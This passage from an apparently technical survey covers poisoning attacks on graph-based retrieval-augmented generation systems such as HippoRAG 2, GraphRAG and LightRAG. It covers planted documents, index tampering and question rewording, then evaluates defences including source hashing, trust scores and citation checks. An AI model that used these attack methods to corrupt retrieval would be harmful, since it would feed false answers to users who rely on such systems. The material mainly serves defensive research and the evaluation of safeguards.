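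Ordinary retrieval can also use a graph that an attacker can target. Large vector databases often use an index called HNSW, which links vectors to their near neighbours so that a search can follow those links instead of comparing the question with every passage. *Poisoning the Neighborhood* (2026) describes planting documents whose positions in this index make searches on a chosen topic more likely to reach them. The attack succeeded up to 31.29% of the time and worked on questions the attacker hadn't seen. It would apply to HippoRAG 2 only if someone ran that system with an index of this kind, since the published method scores every passage.

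### Changing the stored index

An attacker with write access to the index doesn't need to plant text. In *Hop-Decayed Influence*, Park and colleagues use a representative set of questions to choose which nodes to target.

Each node's influence score is the sum of λ^h over every seed of every question, where h is the number of edges on the shortest path from the seed to the node. Seeds more than four edges away add nothing. Park and colleagues set λ to 0.5. In the clean five-node graph, Stanford and Alzheimer's would each score 1.25, Thomas 1.0, and B and C 0.625. PageRank puts the nodes in the same order, so the method picks out roughly the nodes where the limit on score changes is highest. But it ignores the number of edges at each node, so it may overrate nodes behind a hub.

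The attacker then changes the chosen nodes in one of three ways. A semantic attack adds false associations to their summaries, and a structure attack links them to unrelated nodes. A score attack lowers the highest stored scores to the median and raises middling ones to the maximum. The table shows the best version for each system and test set. An attack succeeds if it turns a correct answer into a wrong one.

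| System and test set | Type of attack | Success (%) | GragPoison success (%) | Items changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GraphRAG, HotpotQA | Structure | 91.69 | 85.64 | 300 of 6,328 |
| GraphRAG, 2WikiMultiHopQA | Structure | 88.17 | 88.68 | 450 of 9,328 |
| HippoRAG 2, HotpotQA | Structure | 88.24 | 86.28 | 330 of 440,020 |
| HippoRAG 2, 2WikiMultiHopQA | Score | 94.44 | 87.24 | 49 of 311,419 |

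The last row is the most striking, because the attacker changed only 0.016% of the stored items. But it is unclear which scores the attacker changed. HippoRAG 2 runs PageRank afresh for every question, so it has no stored PageRank scores to alter. xuan-van's notes on reproducing the system, *【论文复现】HippoRAG & HippoRAG2*, list the files it saves. These include the graph, the extraction results, a cache of model responses, and embeddings for passages, entities and facts, but no file of node scores.

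Park and colleagues don't specify what they mean by HippoRAG 2's "pre-computed scores". They describe a score for each node, which doesn't fit edge weights. If they do mean edge weights, the score attack is another way of changing links. They also report 88.89% success for a semantic attack on HippoRAG 2, which has no summaries. They built their graphs with the software library networkx, while HippoRAG 2 uses igraph, so they may have tested their own version of the system with extra stored data.

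The structure attack is easier to apply to the published system, because HippoRAG 2 stores its edges. Adding misleading links at 330 frequently visited nodes could plausibly disrupt many searches. But an attacker who can write to these files may have simpler options, because the extraction results contain the full text of every passage.

Some of the paper's figures also don't add up. Park and colleagues report that each change affected an average of 4.57 questions for GraphRAG on HotpotQA. With 300 changes, that makes 1,371 questions, but the sample had only 1,000. The totals for the next two rows of the table are also above 1,000. Some questions may have been counted more than once, but the paper doesn't say so.

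The number of questions behind the success rates is also unclear, because the paper doesn't report how many the system answered correctly before the attack. The two rates for HippoRAG 2 on 2WikiMultiHopQA, 94.44% and 88.89%, match 17 and 16 out of 18, but larger samples could produce the same percentages.

Even at face value, the success rates are only modestly better than GragPoison's, and on GraphRAG with 2WikiMultiHopQA they are slightly worse. GragPoison also doesn't need write access. The main advantage of changing the index is that each change can affect several questions.

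### Changing the question

*GraphRAG-LTM* (Tang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) rewords the question and leaves the documents unchanged. Its main tests use KG2RAG, which retrieves ten chunks by similarity and then follows the triples in those chunks to find more evidence. The attack tries to push the ten chunks that the original question would retrieve down the ranking, so that the graph search starts from the wrong chunks.

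They test three levels of access:

1. The attacker sees only the ranking. A program replaces words in the question with synonyms and keeps each replacement that pushes the original chunks down.
2. The attacker also has the retriever's gradients, which show how changing each word would affect the ranking. This allows a more precise choice of replacements from the retriever's whole vocabulary.
3. The attacker can also delete 5% of the triples in the small graph that the system assembles for the question. The program deletes bridge triples first, which connect the main entities of different documents.

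The program gives the most weight to the highest-ranked chunks, and with ten chunks, the first gets about half of the total. If that chunk drops to tenth place, its contribution to the attacker's loss function falls by 90%, and if it leaves the top ten, its contribution falls to zero. Tang and colleagues allow at most five replacements, and the new question must have a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 to the original.

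They also tested a version that ranks evidence with personalised PageRank. The table gives F1 scores on HotpotQA with Llama 3-8B as the answering model. The KG2RAG column uses Contriever as the retriever.

| Attack | KG2RAG: answers | PageRank version: answers | PageRank version: supporting facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 52.3 | 50.12 | 29.62 |
| Rewording with rankings | 37.6 | 35.29 | 27.15 |
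| Rewording with gradients | 26.2 | 27.96 | 26.94 |
| Gradients and deleted triples | 23.7 | 27.32 | 25.91 |
| PoisonedRAG | 49.0 | 36.68 | 28.14 |
| Universal triggers | 39.2 | 36.05 | 29.35 |

An attacker who rewords the question lowers answer F1 by about 15 points using only rankings and by 22 to 26 points using gradients. Deleting triples as well lowers F1 by only another 2.5 points with KG2RAG and 0.6 points with PageRank.

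Deleted links do more harm when the search has already started in the wrong place. In a test with another retriever, BGE, the F1 score for supporting facts fell from 38.3 to 37.0 when only bridge triples were deleted, to 37.9 when only the question was reworded, guided only by rankings, and to 31.3 when both were done. Tang and colleagues suggest that the graph can recover relevant evidence after a small change to the question, and that removing the bridges prevents this.

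In the PageRank version, rewording the question with rankings lowered answer F1 by 14.8 points but supporting-fact F1 by only 2.5. Universal triggers, short strings of text designed to confuse a model, lowered answer F1 by almost as much while hardly affecting retrieval. Much of the damage may therefore come from the answering model reading a distorted question rather than from worse retrieval. Searching with the reworded question but answering the original one would separate the two effects, but Tang and colleagues don't report such a test.

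Rewording may also change what the question asks. Five replacements could change most of a short question such as "In which district was Alhandra born?", and the only check on meaning is the similarity score. If a replacement changes the name, the system may answer the new question correctly and still be marked wrong.

The attacker must also be able to change someone else's question, because a user who rewords their own question mainly harms their own answer. Tang and colleagues present the first level as an outside user of a service that displays its rankings, but a more realistic attacker might control an app or browser extension that passes questions to the system.

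Unlike HippoRAG 2, the PageRank version starts from retrieved entities and does not match or filter triples. Rewording the question could change which triples HippoRAG 2 matches, which ones its filter keeps, and the weights of all the passage seeds. But the filter could also discard irrelevant triples that the new wording brought in, so the loss could be quite different from that in the PageRank version.

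## Defences and what they have been shown to stop

Filtering documents by source has stopped more attacks on graph systems than looking for suspicious text. In a LightRAG system for UK building rules, a filter that favoured registered documents cut the attack success rate from 15.7% to 2.3% with no measurable loss of accuracy on other questions. But the filter doesn't check whether registered documents are true, and some planted claims still reached the model through the graph.

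There is less research on defences than on attacks. Of the RAG security papers that Mu and colleagues classified, 28.4% were about data poisoning and 14.9% were about general defence frameworks. Many of the results below come from papers written mainly to present an attack.

### Screening the text

A perplexity filter rejects passages whose wording is unusually hard for a language model to predict. Liang and colleagues tested such a filter against GragPoison, their attack that plants false relations. They measured AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen planted text looks more suspicious than a randomly chosen clean one, which is 0.5 for guessing. The filter scored 0.53 on planted text written by GPT-4o and 0.68 on planted text written by Llama.

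Even the higher score is too low to be useful. To catch 80% of the Llama text, the filter had to reject 60% of the clean text. In a collection of 10,000 passages with 100 planted ones, it would reject about 6,020 passages, only 80 of them planted. It is also unclear how Liang and colleagues calculated perplexity, because they name only cl100k_base, a tokenizer, which splits text into tokens but doesn't assign probabilities.

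Fluent text passes a perplexity filter even when it is false, because perplexity measures how predictable the wording is. A sentence that gives the wrong birthplace for the footballer Alhandra reads as naturally as one that gives the right one, and a model with no information about him has no basis for assigning it a higher perplexity.

*A Few Words Can Distort Graphs* reports similar failures for its own attacks, TKPA and UKPA, which edit existing documents. The best detector was a language model that classified chunks as clean or poisoned after seeing a few examples. On TKPA, it found 12% of the altered chunks, and only 14% of the chunks it flagged were altered, for an F1 of 0.13. Its F1 on UKPA was 0.11. TKPA's rewrites keep the original style. UKPA's damage appears only when the extractor fails to connect two mentions of the same entity, so a detector that reads one chunk at a time can't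 detect it.

Another detector compared each chunk's meaning with the original's and found only 6% of UKPA's changes. A defender who has the original can find every edit by comparing the two texts word for word, but deciding which edits are malicious is harder.

Extraction can screen out hidden instructions to the model, such as a command to ignore its earlier instructions. *KEPo* argues that these contain no meaningful entities or relations and so don't enter the graph. This gives little protection to HippoRAG, because its answering model receives the original passages, and only partial protection to GraphRAG's local search, which also gives the model source text.

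### Trusting the source

Liang and colleagues got a much better result by adding a sentence to each passage that rated its trustworthiness, giving clean text 5 out of 5 and planted text 3 out of 5. This cut GragPoison's success rate on MuSiQue from 89.2% to 45.7%. The researchers knew which text they had planted, so every label was correct. The test doesn't show whether a defender could label text as accurately. Even with perfect labels, the system got nearly half of the questions wrong, though it may have got some of them wrong without an attack. Liang and colleagues don't report how the labels affected other questions.

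*Feedback-Assisted Trust Propagation over Document Relation Graphs for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) describes TrustPropRAG, which estimates how trustworthy documents are by spreading trust along links between those that support or contradict each other. These links can come from a natural language inference (NLI) model, which predicts whether one text supports or contradicts another. The model missed many real relations and got some wrong, but TrustPropRAG still beat the systems it was compared with using only these links. Agreement between documents can mislead if an attacker plants several that support each other, as GragPoison does.

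*Poisoning Attacks and Collaborative Defense Framework for LightRAG-Based Construction Regulation Knowledge* tests a simpler rule based on a list of official files and their hashes. A hash is a short fingerprint that changes if any part of the file changes. The rule gives a chunk a trust score of 2 if its document is on the list with a matching hash, and −1 if the chunk can't be traced to the list. The defence combines this score with the chunk's similarity to the question and a penalty for unusual chunks. In a test against a version of GragPoison, every planted chunk scored too low to enter the prompt.

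The filter penalises chunks found by only one search method, and its effect on accuracy with a clean index depended on which search it used for this comparison. With LightRAG's entity search, accuracy didn't change, although the confidence interval included a loss of up to 4.6 points. With the relation search, accuracy fell by 32 points.

The thesis also tested what happens to a genuine document that isn't on the list, using a 2026 amendment and 20 questions that depended on it. The system answered 3 correctly without the amendment, 17 when it was indexed but unregistered, and 16 when it was registered. The filter kept the unregistered amendment's chunks out of the prompt, but its wording still got in through entity and relation descriptions, as planted claims did. The author could check this for 16 of the questions and found the wording in the prompt for 14.

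A stricter system would check documents before indexing, so that rejected text never reaches the extractor. This would keep out planted claims, but also genuine amendments until someone registered them. In this test, such a system would probably have answered only about 3 of the 20 questions.

Checking hashes also catches edits to registered files, including TKPA's and UKPA's, but only if the attacker makes them after registration. If someone registers a copy of a Wikipedia page that an attacker has already altered, the hash will match.

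### Checking the graph and the stored index

A system can also check the graph against trusted facts. The building-rules thesis used a table of 145 official values and removed any relation that contradicted one of them. This had no measurable effect, mainly because the attack made false claims about when a rule applied, without changing the numbers. The planted chunks also stayed in the prompt. The table might work better against an attack that changes a value, but someone has to compile one for each subject.

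Rules for resolving conflicts can help an attacker. The thesis describes a proposed protocol that uses timestamps and confidence to choose between conflicting relations before they enter the graph. GragPoison and KEPo both give their false claims a later date, so a rule that relies on dates written in the text could favour those claims.

*TRIAGE* (2026) monitors extraction, graph structure and retrieval for signs of failure on every question, without labelled answers. It notes that GraphRAG and LightRAG have no such monitoring, so errors at these stages stay hidden until an answer is wrong. But a false relation can be well formed and well connected, so monitoring the quality of the graph may not reveal a successful attack.

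Checks on documents don't help if the attacker changes the stored index, as Park and colleagues did by altering links, summaries and scores. They suggest three defences: keeping a record of the sources behind each summary, checking summaries against the underlying nodes when a question arrives, and using summarising and scoring methods that resist outliers. They tested none of these and expect all three to slow the system down.

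A hash can show whether a file has changed since the indexing program wrote it, provided the attacker can't replace the stored hash as well. Park and colleagues also argue that tampering with a summary is hard to verify because a summary has no single correct version, but a hash check doesn't need one. In the building-rules experiments, a script checked that attacks on copies of the index never changed the clean original.

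Comparing versions of the graph could reveal attacks that enter through documents, but ordinary variation between versions makes such attacks harder to detect. Liang and colleagues note that GraphRAG rebuilds its whole index when the collection changes, so even facts extracted from unchanged text can differ between versions.

Reusing the old extractions for unchanged chunks would remove most of this noise. A reviewer could then look only at relations from new or edited text, starting with those that compete with an existing fact. For GragPoison's Stuxnet example, the comparison would show a new technique beside the old one, but the reviewer would still have to find out whether the malware had changed.

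In *LogicPoison*, Xiao, Chen and colleagues argue that the security of GraphRAG systems depends on the integrity of the graph's connections. Their attack replaces entities in the source text. A hash of the stored index would not catch this, because the program would build a false graph from the altered text and then record a valid hash of it.

### Checks when a question arrives

Liang and colleagues tried two simple changes to how the system answers questions. In one, GPT-4o wrote five paraphrases of each question, and they averaged the results. In the other, they removed a restriction from GraphRAG's prompt so that the model could use its own knowledge. The table shows GragPoison's success rate without either defence and the change in percentage points with each.

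| Question set | No defence (%) | Paraphrased question | Model's own knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| MuSiQue | 91.1 | −1.5 | −2.1 |
| Geography | 81.1 | 0.0 | −2.2 |
| Medicine | 83.5 | −2.9 | −5.8 |
| Cyber-security | 98.2 | 0.0 | −0.9 |

The paper doesn't explain why the rates without a defence are 2 to 8 points higher in the table than in its main results. This gap is at least as large as most of the reductions in the table, so the defences may have had no real effect.

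Paraphrasing the question fails because the new wording still names Stuxnet, so it leads to the same false relation. Paraphrasing should work better against PoisonedRAG, whose poisoned texts copy the question. The test of the model's own knowledge as a defence was weak because the prompt allowed the model to use what it knew but didn't ask it to check the retrieved claims. A newer model with a stricter prompt might catch more false claims about well-known subjects, but it would know little that could help it check a company's private documents.

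Liang and colleagues also generated three answers to each question at a temperature of 0.3 and had a language model compare their reasoning, which should vary if the evidence conflicts. This stopped about 10% of attacks on the geography and medicine sets but didn't work on the cyber-security set. All three answers used the same retrieved material, so a convincing false update could mislead the model in the same way each time. The check also takes more compute, because every question needs three answers and a comparison.

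Alizadeh Noughabi and colleagues presented HoG-GRAG at ACL 2026. According to the LightRAG thesis, it splits a question into an ordered series of simpler ones, checks the evidence for inconsistencies at each hop, and removes the entities and relations that appear compromised. It might split the question about mitigating Stuxnet into "Which technique does the malware use?" followed by "How can that technique be mitigated?"

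This design is well suited to detecting GragPoison, which usually leaves the true relation in the graph. Checking the first hop would reveal two competing techniques. Checking only the second might reveal nothing wrong, because the advice about the false technique can be accurate. The design would be less likely to catch a false relation presented as an update, since the old and new facts don't contradict each other. It would also be less likely to catch an attack that edited the only document containing the true fact.

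### Protecting a PageRank ranking

Of the tests described here, only those by Park and colleagues apply defences to HippoRAG 2. They report that a perplexity filter missed at least 99.79% of their changes to its index and that a paraphrase check missed at least 99.27%. As they acknowledge, both methods look for unusual text, whereas the best attacks on HippoRAG 2 changed links and scores. The high miss rates were therefore almost guaranteed.

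The percentages are also hard to interpret. On 2WikiMultiHopQA, the attacker changed only 49 items, so detecting a single one would lower the share missed to 98%. The reported 99.79% must be a share of something else, but the paper doesn't explain what.

Trust scores could be built into the walk itself. In the earlier example with the invented professor M, suppose the system gives links from the false passage a quarter of their normal weight. M's score, calculated by hand, then falls from 0.111 to 0.037, while Thomas Südhof's rises from 0.111 to 0.148.

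This wouldn't be enough in the first HippoRAG, which adds up the scores of the phrases in each passage. The false passage contains both seeds and would score 0.704, compared with 0.481 for each true passage. Multiplying the false passage's total by its trust score as well would reduce it to 0.176 and put the true passages ahead. As with Liang and colleagues' labels, this works only if the system can identify which source to distrust.

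### Defences borrowed from ordinary retrieval

Some defences for ordinary retrieval don't transfer easily to a graph. *ProGRank* (Yin, Qi and Cheng, 2026) slightly perturbs the match between a question and a passage and demotes passages whose match looks unstable. This requires gradients from a dense retriever. HippoRAG 2 uses such a retriever to choose its seeds, so *ProGRank* could apply at that stage, but it wouldn't detect a passage that ranks high because of its links.

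*ReliabilityRAG* (2025) uses a document's rank to help decide how far to rely on it. Its main method generally beat the alternatives under corpus poisoning, but it usually did better when the poisoned document ranked tenth than when it ranked first. That is a disadvantage against GragPoison, which adds supporting relations to raise the false relation's rank. *ShieldRAG* (2026) reports competitive results against single and mixed attacks, but it too was developed for ordinary retrieval.

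*DMI-RAG*, a 2026 poster by Fei, Fei and colleagues, compares their graph defence with five methods from ordinary retrieval. One of these, RobustRAG, splits the passages into groups, produces an answer from each group separately and then combines the answers, so that a few poisoned passages can't control the result. Multi-hop questions are difficult for this method because the facts needed for an answer may end up in different groups.

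DMI-RAG trains the answering model to cope with two kinds of damage to the graph. Semantic corruption changes what a relation means, for example from "founded" to "sold". Structural corruption adds or removes links and can break a chain of facts. To handle semantic corruption, the model learns to prefer answers based on a clean graph to answers based on a corrupted one. To handle structural corruption, it learns to represent harmless variations of the same graph similarly and damaged versions differently. During training, a second model produces increasingly difficult corruptions and a third produces the harmless variations.

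The table shows results on HotpotQA when Fei and colleagues corrupted 30% of the links in a graph based on Wikidata. All methods used the model Qwen-7B.

| Method | Share of clean score lost (%) | Exact match, corrupted graph (%) | Exact match, clean graph (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DMI-RAG | 13.9 | 39.8 | 46.2 |
| ATM | 29.9 | 30.2 | 43.1 |
| RobustRAG | 30.7 | 28.9 | 41.7 |
| RAAT | 33.1 | 28.1 | 42.0 |
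| RetRobust | 33.5 | 27.4 | 41.2 |
| Self-RAG | 44.0 | 22.3 | 39.8 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 49.0 | 19.5 | 38.2 |

DMI-RAG has the highest accuracy on both graphs, so its resistance to corruption doesn't lower its accuracy on clean questions. When 10% of the links were corrupted, it lost 4.2% of its score, while ATM lost 12.3%. Removing the training against semantic corruption lowered exact match by 4.0 points, and removing the structural training lowered it by 2.2.

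Fei and colleagues spread corruption over 30% of a graph, which may leave many questions unaffected. An attacker who plants text in documents may add very few relations, but they are exactly the ones a question needs. The test also started from an existing knowledge graph, so its results don't cover planted text that misleads an extractor.

The poster describes three attackers who know how the defence works and concludes that all three fail, but it gives no answer accuracy for these attacks. For one of them, it reports a detection rate of 100% without explaining what the system detects, although its main results measure answer quality rather than attack detection. The claim that the defence resists adaptive attackers therefore has little support.

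Training takes three or four rounds of about 13 hours each on 16 A100 GPUs, or roughly 620 to 830 GPU-hours. The trained model also takes 38% longer to answer.

### Checking the answer

The last chance to stop a false claim is after the model has written its answer. The LightRAG thesis used an NLI model to check each sentence against the evidence it cited. If the evidence didn't support a sentence, the system withheld the answer and told the user to consult the original document. The next table compares this citation check with the source filter and the graph check, and counts refusals as wrong answers.

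| Defence | Attack success (%) | Refusals on targeted questions (%) | Correct on targeted questions (%) | Correct on other questions (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15.7 | 0.0 | 42.1 | 89.7 |
| Source filter | 2.3 | 0.0 | 85.7 | 92.3 |
| Graph check | 16.7 | 0.0 | 44.9 | 87.2 |
| Citation check | 4.6 | 72.2 | 4.6 | 15.4 |
| Source filter and citation check | 0.0 | 76.9 | 19.4 | 32.1 |

Adding the citation check to the source filter reduced attack success to zero, but it also lowered accuracy on the targeted questions from 85.7% to 19.4%. In this test, the check refused answers because it couldn't confirm a sentence, never because it found a contradiction, and it refused most true answers for the same reason. An attack success rate of zero therefore means little without the refusal rate. A different NLI model or a less strict rule might refuse less often.

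A citation check also has a basic weakness against poisoning, because it can confirm that the model reported its source accurately but not that the source is right. If an answer repeats a false claim from a planted passage and cites that passage, the citation supports the answer and the check passes.

The thesis then tested three attacks, each designed to evade one of the defences. With all three defences active, no attack succeeded on any question in more than one of three runs, because the source filter kept every planted chunk out of the prompt. The attacks changed the text's wording or claims, but the filter's trust score depends on the list of registered files. A more relevant test would use an attacker who tries to get a false document onto that list.

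With only the citation check active, the attack designed to evade it got 17 of 213 answers through, compared with 5 for the original attack on the same questions. But an attack aimed at the source filter got 18 past the citation check, so tailoring the attack to the citation check doesn't seem to explain the increase.

### Removing false facts after discovery

The first step after finding a wrong answer is to trace it to its source. *GraphRAGProv* (2026) does this for answers that come from a database query on the graph. It records which statements produced each answer, and how they were combined, as a polynomial. The polynomial multiplies statements that were used together and adds alternative routes to the same answer.

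Suppose a is the false statement that Stuxnet uses process hollowing, and b is a true statement about how to mitigate process hollowing. An answer that depends on both has the polynomial ab. If statements c and e together also support the answer, the polynomial is ab + ce. Setting a to zero shows the effect of deleting the false statement. An answer with the polynomial ab loses all its support, while one with ab + ce is still supported by c and e. Each statement also links to its original text, so an investigator can find the document to remove.

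This kind of tracing works only when a graph query can produce the answer. *GraphRAGProv* cites figures from KAG, another system that builds graphs from text. KAG answered 33% of HotpotQA questions, 34% of 2WikiMultiHopQA questions and 18% of MuSiQue questions from the graph. When the graph gives no result, KAG also searches the text.

Deleting a poisoned document may not remove its claims. In HippoRAG 2, an administrator could remove the passage node, its links and any triples that no other passage supports, and the next search would use the corrected graph. In GraphRAG, a language model may already have included the false claim in a merged entity description and several levels of community reports, and it would have to rewrite them all.

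The thesis found a similar problem in LightRAG, whose entity and relation descriptions don't record which document each claim came from. Rebuilding the index from clean documents is the safest solution, but it costs much more with LightRAG or GraphRAG than with HippoRAG 2.
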